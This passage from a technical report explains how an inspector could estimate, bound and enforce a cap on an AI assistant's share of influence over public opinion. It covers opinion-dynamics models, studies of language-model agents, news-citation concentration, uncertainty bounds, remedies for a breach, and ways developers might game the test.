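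With data from too few rounds, many matrices fit equally well. Suppose an inspector sees only the first round of the boiler discussion, in which A, B and C move from £90, £100 and £130 to £102.50, £95 and £110. A's move fits its true weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on A, B and C, but it fits weights of 0, 0.917 and 0.083 just as well. Across all the matrices that reproduce the round, A's influence share ranges from 32% to 62%, so the inspector could not tell whether A meets a 40% cap.

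If the figures are exact, the second round is enough to identify the matrix, because only one matrix fits both rounds. Later rounds help much less, because discussion reduces the variation that the method depends on. By round 4 the three estimates are within £2 of one another, and if people round to whole pounds, the rounding is almost as large as the differences that the inspector is trying to explain.

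Estimating influence weights in a group of n people takes at least n − 1 informative rounds under the DeGroot model and n under the Friedkin–Johnsen model. He et al. had 20 rounds for five language models, which is enough in theory. A city of a million people would need about a million rounds. Separate topics can supply some of these rounds, because people start each topic with new differences of opinion, but only if they give each source the same weight on every topic.

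The usual workaround is to assume that the matrix is sparse, meaning that each person listens to only a few others. Under favourable conditions, the number of rounds needed grows with the number of sources per person and only slowly with the population. For a million people with ten sources each, the theory suggests hundreds of rounds would be enough, instead of a million. These conditions include opinions that vary almost independently from person to person, but friends' opinions don't vary that way.

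Sparse fitting is also risky for measuring an assistant's influence because it pushes small weights to zero, and an assistant may have a small weight for nearly everyone. The leader who gets 1% of each follower's attention and gives the followers 1% of its own holds half of all influence, yet a sparse fit could remove it from every row. The fitting method should exempt the assistant's column.

Another shortcut is to assume that people weight each source by how often they see its messages. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) compared this with fitting a separate weight for every link among 30 language-model agents. Separate weights fitted the training data slightly better but predicted new discussions no better, or only a little better. In one of the two cases, the error in the predicted average opinion rose from 0.249 to 0.310. However,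 all the agents in a discussion ran on the same model and saw a random sample of their neighbours' posts, so there was little variation for separate weights to capture, whereas people differ far more in whom they trust.

A frozen assistant's influence is hard to separate from that of anything else that stays constant, such as a shared prejudice or a newspaper that always takes the same position, because each pulls opinions towards a fixed point in every round. The fit can measure their total pull but not how much each contributes. The best opportunity to separate them comes when the model changes. If the assistant's answer to some question shifts overnight, the inspector can see how far the population's opinion moves with it.

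### Whether people average at all

These estimates assume that a stable weight exists. The evidence for this is fairly good for a single piece of advice, and Liu and Sinchaisri cite experiments on advice to support treating people's revisions as weighted averages. The student groups that discussed risky choices provide some evidence over several rounds.

There is little evidence beyond small groups. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* notes that tests of averaging in real social settings are relatively rare because data on people are costly to collect. The study of villages in Karnataka used real advice networks but simulated the opinions.

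An inspector can at least run a small test of whether the weight people give to advice is stable, by varying how far the advice is from the person's own view, how it is worded and the day on which they receive it. If the weight stays at about 0.3 throughout, the linear models may fit. If people give a weight of 0.5 to advice close to their own view and none to advice far from it, no single matrix describes them.

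### Populations of language models

Language models are cheaper to test than people, and some accounts in a real network may now be language models. The results for these models conflict.

The closest fits come from made-up topics. He et al. had five copies of the same model discuss what kind of person "Noah" is. The squared gaps between the DeGroot model and the real changes added up to 0.0087 with DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 with Mistral Large. The fitted susceptibilities averaged between 0.82 and 0.98, more than twice the 0.36 for the students. A small gap doesn't prove much alone, because the DeGroot model can also fit unchanging opinions perfectly by assuming that everyone listens only to themselves.

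Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, report an even closer match. Their agents' final beliefs followed the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But this is largely a result of the design, which stores each agent's belief as a number outside the language model and updates it with a nearly linear rule. The language models only convert beliefs into text and text back into numbers.

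Groups of fully open agents started from an average belief of 0.50 and should have ended near it. Groups running on GPT-5.4 did, but those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at 0.15 and those on Llama 4 Scout at 0.01. Each model slightly misread other agents' statements in its own direction, and the errors accumulated.

On real topics, the starting opinions hardly affect the final ones. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* compared the DeGroot forecast with the final opinions of 20 agents on subjects such as veganism, bitcoin and remote work. The forecast correctly predicted whether agents ended up for, neutral or against 32% of the time, no better than guessing. But disagreement halved about as fast as the influence matrix implies.

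Probine and colleagues extended the Friedkin–Johnsen model with a fixed opinion towards which every agent drifts, regardless of its starting opinion and its neighbours. This cut the error in the predicted average opinion on climate change, vaccines and gun control by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04 per round.

A fixed opinion of this kind is mathematically the same as a stubborn source that everyone listens to. In any network, its long-run share of influence is its weight per round divided by the sum of that weight and the starting opinion's weight. Probine and colleagues' fitted weights give the following shares for the model's built-in opinion.

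| | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 98% | 100% | 99% |

Probine and colleagues caution that the term may also capture effects of the prompts and of how they scored opinions. The term may still explain why the studies disagree. Models that start with no view about Noah can average the opinions they receive, while models that start with a view on vaccines return to it.

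Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the averaging assumption. He gave eight small open models a stated belief and a peer's belief, and measured how far each model's belief moved, using the same formula as weight on advice. When the two beliefs clearly differed, between 5% and 24% of the weights were negative, depending on the model, and an influence matrix cannot represent negative weights. The wording of the peer's message also changed the weights for most models.

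Dhayalkar then simulated populations of 10,000 agents from these measurements and found that the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion. This does little to undermine linear models such as DeGroot's, in which connectivity governs how quickly a group agrees, and influence shares and starting opinions govern where it ends up. However, the starting average and the proportion of agents who refused to change their minds explained at most 23% of the variation, which is a more serious problem for these models. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82. The largest language model had 9 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the leading systems.

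Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that outcomes also stopped depending on the start in a different game, in which pairs of agents earn points for choosing the same one of two words. In small groups, chance could decide which word won. This changed above a certain group size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. Above that size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. Sometimes the winner was the word that single agents had disfavoured.

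Before using any influence matrix that includes AI agents, an inspector should run the same discussion twice from opposite starting opinions. If both runs end at the same opinion, the agents' starting opinions have no meaningful influence shares. All agents that run on the same model are then better described as one stubborn source that holds the model's built-in opinion.

### Whom the system amplifies

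An assistant that searches the web also passes on the influence of the outlets it uses. An outlet gains roughly the assistant's influence share multiplied by the outlet's weight in the assistant's answers, as it would if it had shaped those answers through training. Citations are an observable proxy for that weight.

Carragher matched 9,761 news outlets to their owners, mostly through Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and compared how often AI systems cite each outlet with how much traffic it receives. Carragher measured concentration as the sum of squared shares. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems in the main data, with ratios from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. When outlets were grouped by owner, the ratios ranged from 1.11 to 1.79.

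The systems' citations only partly follow outlet popularity. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. The median correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65, compared with 0.51 between a system's ranking and traffic. If the systems favour the same outlets, they could together give one publisher a large share of influence even if each system meets a cap.

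Carragher also estimated what would happen if all unpaid search traffic in the United States passed through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and then followed their citations. Concentration of ownership would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, since nobody yet knows whether traffic follows citations.

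When users asked in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of these citations, compared with 6.0% when the question was in English, a difference due mainly to Russia and China. An audit that used only English prompts would have missed this preference, and Carragher's main data, which rely on English prompts, did not show it.

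The figures need some discounting because AI answers cite only a few sources, which produces some concentration whichever outlets they choose, and because the prompts behind the main data lean towards the United States. A citation also doesn't prove that the outlet shaped the answer. An inspector with access to the system could test whether it did by removing the outlet from the search results and measuring how much the answers change.

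### Letting participants estimate their own share

All these methods give somebody a central view of the network. Tian and colleagues' alternative, in which people compute their own social power from what their listeners tell them, needs no such view. Each person starts with any guess and updates it by this rule:

new estimate = (1 − own susceptibility) × (1/n + sum over listeners of r × weight × the listener's estimate)

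Here n is the number of people, the weight is the one the listener gives this person, and r is the listener's susceptibility divided by 1 minus that susceptibility. People who give weight to their own opinions count among their own listeners. Tian and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values from any first guesses, even if parts of the network have no contact with one another. They also show that the answer is wrong without the adjustment for how stubborn each person is compared with their listeners.

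In the boiler group with susceptibilities of 0.5, suppose everyone first guesses that they have no power. A's estimate rises to 16.7%, then 29.2%, then 35.4%. After the first round, the gap to the true 41.7% halves each round, and after six rounds the estimate is 40.9%.

An assistant with frozen weights has a susceptibility of 0, so its operator would need only the sum over users. Each user's device could compute that user's term and send only that. But the computation requires the user's susceptibility, and users with a susceptibility near 1 have a disproportionate effect on the sum. The factor r is 9 at a susceptibility of 0.9 and 19 at 0.95, so a small error in estimating the susceptibility of these users could double their contribution.

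## Verifying the cap and keeping it met

After estimating how much attention an AI system gets and how far people yield to others, an inspector needs a written rule that turns the estimates into a verdict. The rule must also specify what happens after a failure, and it shouldn't let a developer comply formally while the system keeps its influence.

### A sample specification

Suppose a country will hold a referendum in a year and wants to limit how much any one AI model can sway opinion on the facts at issue. A regulator could change any entry below, but nobody could apply the rule without all of them.

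| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All adults in the country, and separately the adults in each region |
| Topics | 100 published factual questions that bear on the referendum, each with an answer from 0 to 100 |
| Period | The twelve months before the vote, with a test every three months and after every change to the AI |
| Model | Friedkin–Johnsen, with all copies of one AI, under any brand, as a single stubborn source |
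| Share | The source's social power over people's average final opinion on each question, with the source left out of the average |
| Cap | 2% on every question |
| Confidence level | 95%: the AI passes a question only if the inspector is 95% confident that its share is at most 2% |
| Breach | Within seven days, the AI stops giving its own answer to the failed question and links to several independent sources; it may resume after passing a new test |

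The 2% comes from the worst-case method, for a decision with a 2-point margin.

Uncertainty in the estimates counts against the developer. An AI that is over the cap on even one question has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it would have to pass the test on that question. This strictness also makes it harder for AIs that comply to pass. If the inspector's estimates have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, the estimated share has to be below about 1.5% on every question. To have a 95% chance of achieving that on all 100, assuming independent errors, an AI would need a true share of about 0.5% on each question, a quarter of the cap. The regional tests would make passing harder still.

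### Deciding with known weights

If the inspector knows every weight and susceptibility, the test is a single calculation. Set the AI's opinion to 1 and everybody's starting opinion to 0. The point where person i's opinion settles is then vᵢ, the weight of the AI in that person's final opinion. Write aᵢ for the person's susceptibility and bᵢ for their direct attention to the AI. Then

vᵢ = aᵢ × (bᵢ + the sum, over everyone i listens to, of weight × that person's v)

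This gives one equation per person and one unknown per person. The AI's share is the average of the v's.

If B in the boiler group with susceptibilities of 0.5 moves 10 points of attention from A to an assistant, the equations give a v of 1.2% for A, 7.0% for B and 0.4% for C. The average is 2.9%, so the assistant exceeds a 2% cap even though A and C never use it.

Solving the equations directly takes about a billion billion steps for a million people, and the number grows with the cube of the population. Repeated substitution takes far fewer. The inspector starts with every v at zero and repeatedly recalculates the right-hand sides. If nobody's susceptibility is above 0.8, each round removes at least a fifth of the largest remaining error, so 42 rounds bring every v within 0.01 percentage points of its exact value. With ten sources per person, that is about 420 million multiplications, which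 a laptop can do in seconds.

Getting the data to verify a cap is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis (2026) calls full knowledge of the model's parameters unrealistic and solves a related problem for the worst case, in minutes, on networks of a million people. However, that method allows for uncertainty about starting opinions, which don't affect influence shares, while an inspector has to allow for uncertainty about the weights.

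### A bound that needs no map of the network

One bound holds whoever listens to whom. If nobody's susceptibility exceeds a, and nobody's direct attention to the source exceeds b, the source's share is at most

ab / (1 − a + ab)

This is the one-source formula, used here as a bound for any network.

The proof looks at the person whose final opinion depends most on the source. Let M be the weight of the source in that person's final opinion. The person gives the source at most b of their attention, and everyone else they listen to depends on the source by M at most. Therefore

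M ≤ a × (b + (1 − b) × M)

A lower susceptibility or less direct attention would only make the right-hand side smaller, because M can't exceed 1. Moving the M terms to the left gives M × (1 − a + ab) ≤ ab, and dividing gives the bound. No one's dependence on the source exceeds M, so the average dependence can't either.

The bound applies to each individual, so it also applies to any region or other group the inspector defines. The inspector uses it to calculate, from the cap, the most attention that anyone may give the AI.

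| Highest susceptibility | Attention allowed under a 2% cap | Attention allowed under a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.51% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.23% | 0.58% |
| 0.95 | 0.11% | 0.28% |

These limits on the heaviest user are tight, and in any large population that user will be far above them. The average user's attention is no substitute for the heaviest user's, as the example of the journalists showed, and a single person can make the result badly wrong.

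Suppose one person in a population of 1,000, the hub, copies the AI completely. The other 999 never use it, but each gives the hub 30% of their attention and has a susceptibility of 0.8. Average direct attention to the AI is 0.1%, for which the formula gives a share of 0.4%. The true share for each of the 999, v, solves v = 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × v), which gives about 55%. The proper bound uses the hub's own figures, 100% attention and a susceptibility of 1, and comes out at 100%, which is correct but useless.

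Treating the hub as part of the AI fixes this. Everyone else then gives this enlarged source 30% of their attention, and the formula gives 55%. The same proof works for any list of heavy users, with b set to the most attention that anyone off the list gives to the AI and the listed people combined. So the inspector needs to know who relies heavily on the AI and how large their audiences are, but doesn't need to know the whole network.

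An inspector who surveyed 50 people at random and asked only about their own use of AI would miss the hub 95% of the time. If the inspector also asked whom they listen to, almost any respondent would name the hub, whom the inspector could then interview.

### When each weight has a margin of error

An inspector will often have only a partial map of the network, with an estimate and a margin of error for each weight. Mathematicians model this with an interval-valued Markov chain, in which each probability is known only to lie between two limits. A probability calculated from such a chain is itself an interval, as *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (2018) explains. An influence share is also an interval, because tracing an opinion back through the people who passed it on is such a process. The inspector compares the top of the interval with the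 cap.

To find the top of the interval, the inspector computes everyone's v from the estimated weights. The inspector then ranks each person's sources by v and moves as much weight as the margins allow from the lowest-ranked to the highest. The inspector recomputes the v's and repeats the ranking and moving until no weight moves. Reversing the ranking gives the bottom.

In the boiler group with the assistant, suppose each weight could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points, but the inspector is sure about who doesn't listen to whom. The assistant's share is highest, at 3.5%, if B gives the assistant 12% instead of 10%, A shifts some attention from C to B, and C shifts some from their own opinion to A. The lowest possible share is 2.3%, so the assistant breaks a 2% cap whatever the true weights are. It might or might not meet a 3% cap, and under the sample specification it would fail.

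This procedure stops after a manageable number of rounds even in the worst case. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* for processes in which every probability has a margin of error and payoffs shrink by a constant factor at each step. That factor corresponds to a susceptibility that everyone shares. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) extend the result to a limit on the total error in each person's weights. They also reduce the guaranteed maximum number of rounds from about n⁴ to about n³ for n people, ignoring logarithms. This maximum is still enormous for a large country, though the boiler group needed only one adjustment.

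For some other ways of measuring error, such as the ordinary straight-line distance between the estimated and true weights, computing the exact answer has been shown to be at least as hard as a problem about sums of square roots that has been open since 1976. An inspector can still check a cap, because that requires accuracy only to a fraction of a percentage point, which repeated substitution provides.

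Sometimes we don't know whether a link exists. With 100 uncertain links there are about 10³⁰ possible networks, too many to check one by one. Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009), in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection*, find the largest and smallest PageRank a web page could have when some links are uncertain. Tian and colleagues point out that PageRank equals social power when everyone has the same susceptibility.

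Csáji and colleagues use the fact that a page's PageRank is 1 divided by the average time a random surfer takes to return to it. If the surfer comes back every 20 steps on average, the page's PageRank is 5%. A page's PageRank is therefore largest when its return time is shortest. They put a junction on each uncertain link, which either lets the surfer through or sends them back without adding any time. This gives a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, whose size grows with the number of pages plus the number of uncertain links. The solution time grows with the cube of that sum, times the length of the input.

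The problem becomes much harder if the inspector takes into account how uncertain links depend on one another, such as when either Ann or Bob reads a certain newsletter, but not both. Csáji and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with such either-or pairs, so no known method stays fast on every large case. The inspector could safely ignore the either-or information, because doing so can only raise the upper limit. Using it would require a slower exact method, such as the integer programming in *A Note on Valid Inequalities for PageRank Optimization with Edge Selection Constraints* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2024).

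These worst cases all assume that every estimate is wrong in the most harmful direction. If a million people each devote an estimated 1% of their attention to the AI, give or take 1 percentage point, the worst case is 2% for everybody. At a susceptibility of 0.8, that raises the AI's share of influence from 3.8% to 7.4%. Independent errors would almost never line up like this, so interval methods will fail some AIs that are within the cap.

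Better data on a few people can narrow the interval a great deal. *Robustness of large-scale stochastic matrices to localized perturbations* (Como and Fagnani, 2013) bounds how far shares can move when only a few people's weights change. The bound depends on how many steps a trail of attention takes to reach those people, compared with how many it takes before its starting point stops mattering, and on how readily the trail leaves them. The usual error formulas don't help here, because they multiply the size of the change by a factor that typically becomes very large as the network grows.

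With a susceptibility of 0.8, a trail no longer depends on where it started after about five steps. It takes about four steps to reach a hub that gets 30% of everyone's attention, so an error in that hub's weights can change the whole result. It would take about 1,000 steps to reach someone who gets 0.1%, so the inspector could be entirely wrong about that person with little effect. The inspector should therefore spend most of the measuring budget on people with large audiences.

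### Correcting a breach

If everyone gives an assistant 5% of their attention and has a susceptibility of 0.8, the assistant's share of influence is 16.7%. To bring it down to 2%, people could cut their attention to the assistant to about 0.5%, or keep the 5% and cut their susceptibility to 0.29. Susceptibility applies to every source, so the second option would also make people listen much less to one another, and each person would keep 71% of their own starting error instead of 20%. Reducing attention is therefore the better remedy where the developer can do it.

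Tian and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with the weights fixed, changing susceptibilities can produce any division of influence if and only if a chain of attention leads from every person to every other. In the original boiler group, each person has a third of the influence when A's susceptibility is 0.6 and B's and C's are 0.43, or when A's is 0.94 and B's and C's are 0.88. In both cases A, who gets the most attention, has to be the most open to the others.

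The theorem doesn't cover a frozen assistant, because the assistant listens to nobody. Tian and colleagues also give the exact conditions for such networks, which still allow the assistant's share to be arbitrarily low but no longer allow everyone to stay highly open. In the boiler group, influence can circulate among people indefinitely, but when people listen to a frozen assistant, some of it is lost to the assistant on every pass.

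A correction can also shift excess influence to another source. In the example with 1,000 people, reducing the hub's susceptibility from 1 to 0.037 would bring the AI's share down to 2%. But Tian and colleagues show that people who yield less take back influence from those they listen to, directly or through others. The hub's own starting opinion would then carry 53% of the influence, so the AI would meet the cap while the population depended mostly on one person.

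In the worst case, the number of steps needed to find the right susceptibilities grows with the cube of the population. Tian and colleagues' method can also handle limits on how far each person's susceptibility may change, but they leave budgets for the changes to future work.

They argue that susceptibility is easier to change than people's ties to one another, for example through anti-fraud education. The operator of an AI agent can set its susceptibility directly. But an authority that worked out how open each citizen should be, and then nudged them there, would have more influence over public belief than the assistant it was regulating. It would also have to make some people more credulous, as in the boiler group, where A has to yield more than the others. Who does the adjusting matters a great deal, because a government has an interest in how a referendum turns out and a developer has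 an interest in being trusted.

General education seems legitimate because it is public, treats everyone alike and leaves people free to ignore it. Changes to the product that people can see, such as asking users for their own estimate before showing the assistant's, also seem legitimate. Secretly targeting individuals does not seem legitimate, even if the calculation behind it is right.

People could also adjust their own susceptibility. Tian and colleagues describe a procedure in which everyone does this by exchanging numbers with their neighbours, without a central authority. It aims for an unbiased average, not a cap. Everyone has to know how biased they are and have at least one neighbour who errs in the opposite direction. Tian and colleagues note that the second condition fails in an echo chamber. The first is also hard to meet, because few people could state their own bias.

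The sample specification therefore requires the developer to change its own product. When the assistant links to independent sources on a failed question, people give less attention to its answer and listen to one another as much as before. The remedy takes time to work because a hub may keep repeating what the assistant told it last month. The new test should therefore wait until people have had time to pass on the change.

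### Ways to pass the test and keep the influence

A developer could sell one model under five names, each with a 1.9% share. An inspector who tested them separately would pass all five, though together they would hold 9.5%. The inspector could detect the shared model because all five would choose the same wrong answer on questions with many possible wrong answers, and their answers would change on the same day.

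Averaging hides concentrated influence. If an assistant has a 1% share on 99 questions and 60% on the last, its average is 1.6%, which is under the cap even if the last question decides the referendum. Similarly, a 50% share in the week before the vote and 1% in the other 51 weeks averages 1.9% over the year. A large gap between the average and the highest single result is a warning sign. A developer might also define topics so broadly that the damaging question is hidden inside a larger one. The inspector can detect this by regrouping the questions and checking whether the verdict changes. The sample specification therefore sets a cap on each published question, but it would also need to apply the cap to shares measured over shorter periods.

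Influence through relays is harder to detect, because the people affected may never have used the assistant. A developer could offer it free to journalists, teachers or the makers of other chatbots and still report very low use among the public. This influence can be detected by checking whether the opinions of people who don't use the assistant move when its answers change. In the hub example, if the assistant's answer to a question rose by 10 points, the average opinion among the 999 people who never open it would eventually rise by 5.5. A wrong figure that only the assistant gives is also evidence if non-users repeat it, since it is unlikely to have reached them by another route.

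Finally, an AI that passes the test may later exceed the cap, even if the only change is that people use it more. At a susceptibility of 0.8, a rise in direct attention from 0.5% to 1% increases its share of influence from 2.0% to 3.8%. The developer should be able to see this growth in its logs before the next test.

Retraining is harder to handle because it can turn the AI into an aggregator, a case the model in the specification doesn't cover. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* warns that such an AI trains on beliefs it helped to create, so its training data contains less independent information. One sign is that an old mistake returns in the new version, with people's own posts now appearing to support it. The inspector can look for such mistakes by asking each version the same 100 questions and tracing the changed answers back to their sources.

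If every change triggered a test, an AI that learns continuously would need one every day. The specification could instead require a test whenever any of the 100 answers has moved by more than 2 points since the last test. That threshold can miss retraining that leaves the answers unchanged but increases the AI's influence, for example by making it update more slowly. So the developer would also have to report how often it retrains the AI and whose writing it uses.
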